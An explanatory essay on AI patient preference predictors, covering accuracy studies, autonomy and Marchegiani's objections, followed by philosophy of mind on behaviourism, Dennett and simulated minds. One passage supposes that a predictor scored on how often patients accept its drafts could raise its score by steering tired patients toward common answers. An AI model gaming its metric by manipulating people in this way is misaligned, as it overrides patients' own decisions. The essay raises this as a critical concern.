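An unconscious patient can't decide about her own treatment, so a prediction might have to stand in for her decision. Funer and Hempeler (2026) write in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* that between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital can't decide for themselves when important treatment choices come up. Ideally the patient has written an *advance directive*, a document that gives instructions for this situation. Many people never write one, and those who do are often too vague. In these cases a *surrogate*, usually a close relative, decides by *substituted judgement*, which means trying to choose what the patient would have chosen. If nobody has any idea what she would have wanted, the surrogate chooses whatever seems best for her.

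Surrogates are often wrong about what a patient would choose. A 2006 review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler found that surrogates correctly predicted 68% of patients' choices in hypothetical cases. Many also find deciding for a patient distressing and feel guilty about it afterwards.

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *Patient Preference Predictor*. Researchers would ask many people which treatments they would want in various situations, and record facts such as their age, religion and education. A statistical model would then estimate an incapacitated patient's preference from the answers of people like her. If 80% of them said they would refuse a ventilator, for example, the model would give an 80% probability that she would too. Rid and Wendler thought that doctors and relatives could treat the result as something to discuss, as a default that relatives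 could overrule, or as a stronger default that only a compelling reason could displace.

Ten years later Brian Earp and colleagues including Rid and Wendler proposed a personalised version, a language model with extra training on one patient's emails, social media posts, medical records or answers to questions about treatment. It would in effect be a digital twin that doctors could consult about her care.

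### How accurate the predictors are

A predictor based on population data now exists as a prototype. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Georg Starke, Ralf Jox and their colleagues used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used information that a health record would probably contain, and a third added more detailed information about the person's preferences. The highest accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models were more accurate than the participants' own partners.

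That comparison is more informative than comparing 70.6% with the 68% from the 2006 review, because the review covered many other treatments. But judging the best model's accuracy also requires a base rate. If 65% of the participants wanted resuscitation, a rule that answered yes for everyone would be 65% accurate, and the best model would have removed only about 16% of the rule's errors ((70.6 − 65) / 35).

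Language models have reached similar accuracy. Cheng reports in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* that GPT-4 correctly predicted about 70% of people's choices between hypothetical treatments after seeing some of their other answers. In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten, then levelled off, so asking more questions of the same kind may not help much.

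The accuracy of predictions also depends on the method. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested predictions of how individuals would choose between patients who need a transplant. Giving language models 20 of a person's earlier decisions barely improved their predictions. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions was right 82% of the time, so the decisions contained information about the person that the language models failed to use.

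Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, cite the 85% accuracy of Park and colleagues' interview-based agents and argue that similar accuracy in medicine would be much better than that of most surrogates. However, the 85% is measured relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers when retested, while the surrogates' 68% is the share of all answers they predicted correctly. If patients repeated their own answers 80% of the time, surrogates would also score 85% on Park's scale.

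All these figures come from people who could still say what they wanted. Nobody can check a prediction this way for the patients it is meant for, because they can't answer at the time and some die without regaining the ability to. Even those who recover may answer differently than they would have before, especially if the illness has changed their values.

Earp and colleagues accept this, but reply that it applies equally to a husband's or doctor's guess. They suggest comparing all the methods on healthy people's answers to hypothetical cases, and where possible on people who are about to lose the ability to decide. This is a fair way to rank the methods, but it may overstate how well any of them works. A healthy person who imagines life on a ventilator may misjudge it as badly as a smoker misjudges a craving when not having one, and a predictor that matched her answer would repeat her mistake.

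### From preferences to autonomy

Supporters want more from these predictors than correct guesses. They hope to respect patients' *autonomy*, or their right to run their own lives. The bioethicist Marco Annoni, a critic, set out the reasoning behind this hope, and Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, reproduce it in their reply:

1. Substituted judgement makes it possible to respect the autonomy of patients who can't decide.
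2. Respecting their autonomy means choosing what they would choose.
3. Choosing what they would choose requires identifying their treatment preferences.
4. A personalised predictor can identify those preferences.
5. So using the predictor makes it possible to respect their autonomy.

Annoni rejects the first two steps, and Earp and colleagues say they never relied on those steps. They agree that autonomy involves more than getting the treatment one prefers. The accuracy tests measure only whether a predictor can identify preferences, so the rest of the argument would need support even if every prediction were correct.

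Choosing what a patient would choose can conflict with his values. A man might fear needles so much that he would refuse an injection he needs, although he badly wants to live. The commentator Schwan asked whether a predictor should aim at the choice he would make or the one that fits his values. Earp and colleagues answered that it should aim at his values, so doctors should give him the injection.

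That is a sensible answer, but it makes the tests harder to interpret, because they count a prediction as correct when it matches what a person says she would choose. A predictor that gave the choice the man would make without his fear would be marked wrong. To mark it right, the testers would have to decide which of his choices express his values and which are mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that no record of his behaviour can settle that without further assumptions.

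### Statistics about other people

Another objection is that a doctor could reach the right answer in the wrong way. In *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, Sharadin compares predictors based on population data with statistical sentencing. A judge shouldn't give an offender a longer sentence on the grounds that people of the same race reoffend more often, but should consider only what bears causally on whether this offender will reoffend. In Sharadin's view, a decision about resuscitating a patient should likewise depend only on what disposes that patient to want it or not.

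A court punishes the offender against his will, whereas doctors are trying to give the patient what she wants, and they have to do something even if they know nothing about her. A statistic can also be good evidence of what someone would choose without being anyone's reason for choosing it. If people from Anna's home town tend to refuse ventilators, it is slightly more likely that she would refuse one, but being from that town is not a reason for her to do so.

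Some patients may still care how others decide for them. Suppose Anna could choose either her brother or her sister to speak for her in hospital. Her brother thinks as she does and would go through her reasons, but he would pick the treatment she wanted 60% of the time. Her sister would use rules of thumb about people from their town and be right 75% of the time. Many people would choose the sister because they care more about what happens to them than about how she decides. But choosing the brother wouldn't be a mistake, and if Anna chose him, an accurate prediction of the treatment she wanted would leave out her wish about who should decide and how.

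Surveys suggest that most people would accept the use of statistical predictors of patients' preferences. In one described in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025), 78.9% of 1,169 respondents wanted such a predictor to play a part if they couldn't decide for themselves, while 15.2% didn't. But only 7% wanted doctors to follow it over their family's objections.

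### Unnecessary or unhelpful

The personalised predictor was supposed to answer Sharadin's objection by using the patient's own words. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that it can't do this in any useful way:

1. Either the patient's emails, posts and other records contain evidence of what she would want, or they don't.
2. If they do, her family and doctors would do better to read that evidence themselves, so the predictor is unnecessary.
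3. If they don't, the model has to rely on patterns in what other people have written, so the predictor is unhelpful.

Marchegiani's example is Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and will be completely paralysed if she survives. Suppose that a month earlier she told a close friend, in a long and thoughtful conversation, that she could imagine nothing worse than living like that on a machine. A model trained on her messages might correctly predict that she would refuse life support. But her family would learn more from the conversation itself, including how recent and serious it was. If Alice had never written about anything like this, the model would still produce an answer, perhaps in her style, and her family might take it for her view.

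More often the evidence would be mixed. Alice may have told her family for years that turning off life support is a sin, and only recently told a friend that she was losing her faith. Training of this kind tends to favour whatever she wrote most often, so the model would probably reproduce the older view. Its developers could give recent or private messages more weight, but this wouldn't help if she was still expressing the old view in private messages to her family because she feared they would judge her.

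Marchegiani instead proposes a tool that would search Alice's records for passages relevant to the decision and show them word for word, sorted into those for and against treatment, with the date and source of each. If she had written nothing relevant, it would return few or no useful results, which is better than inventing a preference. A serious drawback is the risk to privacy, since a search for her views on life support might show her husband evidence of an affair.

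The dilemma is strong when the evidence is a single clear statement, but it doesn't account for evidence that is useful only in combination. Suppose Alice made 11 remarks about illness and independence, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards her real preference. If the remarks were independent, following the majority would give the right answer about 75% of the time. Real remarks are rarely independent, so the gain would be smaller, but a model might combine them better than a distressed relative with a long list of quotations. Marchegiani concedes in a note that accuracy is an empirical question, and asks that any test compare the predictor with the search tool as well as with surrogates. That seems to be the right test, but nobody has run it.

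Earp and colleagues suggest that a predictor could also give reasons that people can check. It might cite an email a man wrote after seeing a friend's father left unable to speak by a stroke, saying that he would never want to be kept alive like that. Language models can invent such evidence, so it would help that the man's family could look for the email. Once they found it, though, they would be relying on the email rather than on the prediction, as Marchegiani recommends.

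### Better than a fallible relative

Earp and colleagues answer most objections to a predictor by comparing it with the alternatives. Critics say that a predictor can't be certain, doesn't understand the patient's reasons and works from an incomplete record. But relatives also guess, misremember conversations and confuse what they want with what the patient wanted, and some patients have no relatives. Another alternative is for more people to write advance directives, but decades of campaigns have had limited success, and one review found no evidence that planning ahead makes patients more likely to receive the care they wanted.

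Earp and colleagues point out that knowing whether a grandfather wants treatment is useful even without knowing why. That is true as long as he considered the situation he is now in. If he refused a ventilator because he feared being a burden, and his daughter has since retired and wants to look after him, his reason affects what he would say now.

How good a predictor has to be depends on what people use it for. Suppose a daughter is right 68% of the time and a predictor 70.6% of the time about a choice with two options, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that they are right when they agree is

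(0.68 × 0.706) / (0.68 × 0.706 + 0.32 × 0.294) ≈ 0.84

If they disagree, the chance that the predictor is right is

(0.32 × 0.706) / (0.32 × 0.706 + 0.68 × 0.294) ≈ 0.53

Agreement with the predictor should therefore reassure the daughter a good deal, while disagreement leaves the question almost open. Critics worry that she might defer to the predictor anyway, because it gives a definite answer and she has only her impressions. Earp and colleagues reply that doctors already ask relatives to justify their views, that families could decline to use the predictor, and that disagreement might lead her to notice that she was arguing for what she herself wanted. They also insist that people, not the predictor, should remain responsible for the decision.

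### Evidence and authority

Accuracy makes a prediction better evidence of what a patient would choose. For Harari's argument to work, accuracy must also give the predictor a claim to decide. Medicine can test this directly, because doctors also treat patients who can speak for themselves. Suppose a predictor is right about Anna's medical choices 99% of the time. It predicts that she will agree to an operation, and she refuses. Her doctors may ask whether she has understood the risks, but if she has, they can't operate on the grounds that the predictor is nearly always right. They would have needed to ask her even if the prediction had been correct.

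Annoni uses a similar case against the predictors themselves. If acting on a patient's presumed values were enough to respect her autonomy, a doctor could secretly give a competent patient a placebo whenever she would probably approve. Earp and colleagues reply that respect for autonomy takes different forms. A patient's own decision comes first if she is competent to make one. Otherwise, her doctors should follow her advance directive or, if she has none, what they can infer about her values. This is a good answer to Annoni, but it also means that a predictor, however accurate, matters only because the patient can't decide.

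The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, whom Funer and Hempeler quote, draw a related distinction about advance directives. They call a directive "performative, not merely evidentiary", meaning that the patient makes a decision by signing it, much as someone gives away her house by signing a will. Suppose Anna has signed a directive refusing resuscitation, and a predictor that is right 90% of the time predicts that she would now want it. If her directive were only evidence, her doctors would have to ask how often such documents match what patients would choose, and they might follow the predictor instead. On Buchanan and Brock's view, Anna has already decided, and a better estimate of what she would have decided can't replace her decision.

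The distinction is harder to apply to an old or vague directive. If Anna wrote "no machines" 20 years ago, her doctors have to work out whether she meant to rule out two days on a ventilator after an operation. A prediction could help them interpret her decision without replacing it.

A patient could also give a predictor authority herself. The 7% of respondents who wanted doctors to follow the prediction even if their family objected could say so in a signed document, just as other people appoint a sister or a friend. The predictor's accuracy would be a good reason to choose it, but its authority would come from their signature. Doctors would normally have to listen to an appointed sister even if she predicted the patient's choices much less accurately.

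Earp and colleagues also discuss a proposal to have the predictor draft an advance directive while the patient is still well, so that she could correct and approve it. This avoids the problem of checking the prediction, because she can give the answer herself. Unlike an unconscious patient, however, she could be influenced by the predictor. Sharadin warns that a system rewarded only for accuracy might shape people's preferences, as Bob's recommendation system did. If developers scored the system by how often patients accepted its drafts, it could raise its score by steering them towards common answers, and a tired patient might sign whatever appeared on the screen. But if Anna reads the draft, crosses out a line and signs the rest, her doctors can follow her own decision, including her rejection of the line that the predictor got wrong.

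## What matching behaviour shows about a mind

Suppose the hospital's predictor improves until Anna never crosses out a line, and it answers any question as she would. According to *behaviourism*, the view that having a mind is being disposed to behave in certain ways, the predictor would then have captured her mind, and would even have a mind like hers. In one version of this view, "Anna is in pain" means roughly that she is disposed to wince, cry out and ask for a painkiller. If it means nothing more, a model that gets her behaviour right in every possible situation has left nothing out.

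### Pain that nobody shows

Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, imagines a community of "super-spartans" who think it shameful to show pain. After years of training, they do not wince or scream, and they mention their pain only in a pleasant voice, though they dislike it as much as anyone does. He then imagines "super-super-spartans", who feel pain but show no sign of it, won't admit to it even in words, and pretend not to know what it is. A model could correctly predict that one of these people will touch a red-hot poker and carry on chatting, but its predictions would not indicate that he is in agony.

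Putnam compares pain to a disease. When doctors discovered the virus that causes polio, they concluded that some patients with all the symptoms had never had polio. The word "polio" had referred to whatever normally caused the symptoms, not to the symptoms themselves. In the same way, pain normally causes wincing, but a cause can occur without its usual effects.

*Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms* defends a weaker form of behaviourism, in which pain need not make everyone groan but must make some discoverable difference to how a person is disposed to behave. A super-spartan who hides his pain would presumably scream if he stopped thinking it shameful to scream, and one who wasn't in pain wouldn't. But this disposition depends on what he believes, so the behaviourist has explained pain by referring to another mental state, belief.

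A behaviourist may also object that nobody could find out about such hidden pain. Putnam replies that scientists might discover waves from human brains, along with a simple scheme for decoding them into English. People could confirm that the decoded text matched their thoughts. If the same scheme turned a super-super-spartan's waves into coherent complaints about pain, coincidence would be a very poor explanation. Later evidence could still overturn this reading, for instance if scientists found a second kind of wave that decoded into jokes about fooling them.

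This gives some support to Harari's hope that sensors will reveal what people hide. But Putnam's decoder produces whole sentences, far more than the brain experiments achieved with left and right buttons.

### A machine that looks up its answers

The super-spartans have a mental state without the behaviour. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), describes a machine that has the behaviour without the mind. He begins with the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. A behaviourist might define intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to anything the judge types. Block argues against this definition as follows:

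1. There are only finitely many conversations that people could type in an hour.
2. In principle, then, a team could list all those in which one side's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. A simple machine could search the list for a conversation that begins with everything typed so far, and print the next line.
4. It would reply sensibly to anything for an hour.
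5. But it would have "the intelligence of a toaster".
6. So whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

To support the fifth step, Block describes a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once. He copies each one's moves against the other, so he plays brilliantly without being any good at chess. Similarly, if the machine makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of it. Block adds that the machine would be no more intelligent if the list had come about by accident, because looking up a line is too simple a process.

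*Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects Block's conclusion, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. For example, a judge might ask about this morning's news, which the machine's list can't cover. Block's answer to this objection is that the programmers could make the machine imitate an intelligent castaway who has heard no news for 25 years.

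A more common reply is that nobody could build the machine. Block assumes, arbitrarily, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. The number of possible conversations is then

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The programmers could save space by storing one reply to each thing the judge might type, so that only the judge's 50 sentences multiply the possibilities. That still leaves 10⁷⁵⁰ branches, and there are already 10⁹⁰ by the judge's sixth sentence.

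Block answers that the machine only has to be conceivable, because behaviourism defines intelligence and a conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. He is right about the definition, but conversation can still be good evidence of intelligence. If no list of this kind could fit in the universe, anything that replies sensibly for an hour must be doing something cleverer than looking up its answers.

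Some defenders of the definition therefore add the condition that an intelligent system must avoid this explosion in the resources it needs. Block points out that this condition concerns what happens inside the system, so defenders who add it have given up behaviourism. Many other kinds of system are also possible between a stored list and a human mind. Centaur is not a stored list, but its ability to repeat 256 digits suggests that it doesn't work as people do either.

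### The intentional stance

A system that can't store every answer has to exploit regularities in what people do. Daniel Dennett thought that people's beliefs and desires are regularities of this kind. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways to predict what something will do. The *physical stance* uses its physical make-up and the laws of physics. The *design stance* assumes that it will work as designed, as when someone expects an alarm clock to ring at the time on its dial. The *intentional stance* has four steps:

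1. Treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given what it has been in a position to learn.
3. Work out what it ought to want.
4. Predict that it will act to get what it wants, given what it believes.

Dennett claims that if we can reliably predict something's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it, then it has them, and that having them amounts to nothing more than being predictable in this way. An obvious objection is that we could then attribute desires to a lectern. If we suppose that it believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, we correctly predict that it won't move. Dennett answers that we already knew it wouldn't move, so attributing beliefs and desires to it didn't help us predict anything more.

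The same test applies to Anna. Saying that she wants cigarettes adds nothing to her record if it only predicts another purchase at the kiosk. But if the kiosk moves around the corner and she sees the sign, "she wants cigarettes" predicts that she will go there, while "she stops at the bus stop kiosk" does not.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) offers a way to judge whether beliefs and desires are real or just useful fictions. He argues that a pattern is real if it allows someone to describe the data more briefly than by listing every item, even if nobody has noticed the pattern. For example, recording separately whether Anna bought cigarettes on each of 100 mornings takes 100 bits. Saying that she always buys them except on five listed mornings takes fewer. Each exception takes seven bits to identify, so all five take 35 bits, and the rule needs only a few more.

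Someone could predict behaviour perfectly and still miss a real pattern in it. Dennett, developing an idea of the philosopher Robert Nozick's, imagines Martians who know enough physics to calculate the path of every particle on Wall Street. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors, they predict each movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But they don't see that he or another broker could have ordered the shares in countless other ways with the same effect on the market.

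Dennett then imagines a contest between a Martian and a human. Both observe a woman taking a phone call that makes clear her partner will bring the boss to dinner within the hour and buy wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating details such as how hard the car will brake at a junction five miles away. The human's success would look like magic to the Martian, who lacks the idea that people have plans.

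Dennett's view, if it is right, partly supports the claim that a model can decode a person. On this view, if a model reliably predicts Anna's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to her, then she has those beliefs and desires, because there is no further fact about what she believes and wants. The intentional stance also supplies some of the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann showed an observer needs, since it assumes that people generally want things like food and comfort and act fairly sensibly to get them.

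But his view also counts against Harari's emphasis on biological data and computing power. With enough of both, a company could, like the Martians, predict Anna's every movement without knowing what she wants. To find that out, it would also have to adopt the intentional stance.

Dennett also denies that there is always a fact about what a person really believes. He imagines two observers who interpret a woman called Ella differently. Each predicts her well, each makes mistakes that the other avoids, and neither can improve by copying the other. They might even disagree about whether she will kill herself. Dennett argues that being right about even something so serious wouldn't show that an observer had identified her real beliefs, because the other may predict better elsewhere. In his view, her behaviour may contain two real patterns, with no deeper fact that makes one interpretation the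 correct one.

One friend might think that Anna wants to quit smoking but often gives in, and another that she wants to smoke and enjoys making resolutions. If both predicted her equally well for years, Dennett would accept that there may be no fact about which friend is right, so no sensor could discover it. Many people will find this hard to believe about themselves. Dennett's account also makes patterns very easy to find. The philosopher James McAllister notes that data contain many patterns, and asks how anyone can tell which are evidence of something in the world.

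### Whether the model would feel anything

Dennett's test is easiest to accept for ordinary beliefs, such as the belief that there is milk in the fridge. It is less convincing as a test of feeling. The Martians could predict every groan of a man with toothache without being in pain, just as Ruth predicted Martin's grief without grieving. So a model could predict someone's experiences perfectly without sharing them. It might share them if it reproduced whatever in the person gives rise to them, but philosophers disagree about what that is.

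*Functionalists* hold that something is a mental state because of its causal role, meaning what causes it, how it affects other mental states and what behaviour it leads to. Protevi (2016), in teaching notes on a later paper by Putnam, describes pain as a state that detects damage and leads to avoidance and calls for help. On this view, a computer with states that did these jobs could be in pain. Unlike behaviourists, functionalists also consider what happens between input and output, so they can deny that Block's machine feels anything, since it has no inner states with these roles.

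The philosopher David Chalmers used a thought experiment to argue that experience doesn't require living cells. Suppose surgeons replace Anna's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to signals exactly as the neurons did. She behaves as before and still says that her coffee smells good. If experience required living cells, hers would have to fade or disappear at some point without her noticing, which seems very unlikely. But the chips guarantee that she will keep saying the same things, so her words can't show that she still has the experience.

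Block doubts that simulating someone's thoughts is the same as having them. He imagines a robot that behaves exactly as you would because a computer in its head contains a description of your psychology. He then replaces the computer with a tiny person who speaks only Chinese and has the description in a manual. The robot still says "Heraclitus", as you would, when asked for its favourite philosopher, but the person inside understands neither the question nor the answer.

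Block admits that his argument is only a sketch, and that intuitions about such cases are easy to manipulate. The philosopher William Lycan pointed out that someone shrunk to the size of a molecule inside a real brain would see only molecules bouncing around, and might conclude that nobody there was having an experience.

Other views tie consciousness to biology or physical structure. The philosopher John Searle held that brains produce consciousness through their biology, and that a computer simulation of a brain wouldn't be conscious, just as a simulated storm wouldn't make anyone wet. Functionalists answer that a simulated calculation is a real calculation, and that thinking may be more like calculating than like rain. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's *integrated information theory* holds that consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another. On this theory,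 a conventional computer could simulate every neuron in Anna's brain and have almost no consciousness, because its circuits aren't connected the way her neurons are.

| View | Block's stored list | A simulation of every neuron, on an ordinary computer |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviourism | Has a mind, if its behaviour matches in every situation | Has a mind, on the same condition |
| Functionalism | No mind | Probably has a mind |
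| Searle's biological view | No mind | No mind |
| Integrated information theory | Almost no consciousness | Almost no consciousness |

A digital twin built from a language model falls somewhere between the two columns. Functionalists would have to find out how its inner states are organised, and they can't learn that from its predictive accuracy.

Asking Anna's twin whether it feels anything wouldn't help much. Harnad (1991), in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, points out that the only way to know for certain whether another body has a mind is to be that body, so in practice everyone relies on some form of Turing test. That test works reasonably well with other people, who resemble us in many ways besides what they say. It works badly with Anna's twin, because its developers trained it to answer as she would. If she would say she is desperate for a cigarette, an accurate twin will say so too,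 whether or not it feels anything.

### Simulated people and moral standing

Something has *moral standing* if how we treat it matters for its own sake. Most philosophers think that anything capable of suffering has it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom worried that a very capable AI system might create a huge number of detailed simulations of people to study human psychology. If the simulations were conscious, the system could make them suffer during its experiments and destroy them when they were no longer useful. Bostrom called this *mind crime*.

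Suppose a company runs 10,000 detailed simulations of Anna's first hour of craving to learn how she would cope without cigarettes. If there is a 1% chance that such simulations feel what she would feel, the expected amount of craving is 100 hours. Integrated information theory implies there would be practically none, while functionalism implies there could be 10,000 hours if the simulations copy the organisation of her brain closely enough.

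The risk that a predictive model could suffer depends on how it works, not on how well it predicts. A simulation of Anna's brain with one wrong setting might predict her badly and still suffer, while the rule that she always buys cigarettes is right 95% of the time and cannot suffer. Statistical models that predict her behaviour without copying the processes behind it might avoid the problem, though nobody knows how accurate such a model could become before it had to copy some of those processes.

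Recent philosophical work on *digital duplicates*, or partial digital copies of real people, has focused more on the people involved than on the copies. John Danaher and Sven Nyholm proposed conditions under which making and using one would be acceptable. The person copied must consent, the duplicate must do some good, its makers must limit the risks, and the people who deal with it must know what it is. The situation must also not call for the real person.

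Even a perfect copy can fail that last condition. Suppose Anna's twin writes to a friend in hospital exactly the message Anna would have written. The friend may still reasonably feel let down to learn that Anna didn't write it, because she wanted to hear from Anna. The twin's message shows at most what Anna would have said if she had made the effort to write.
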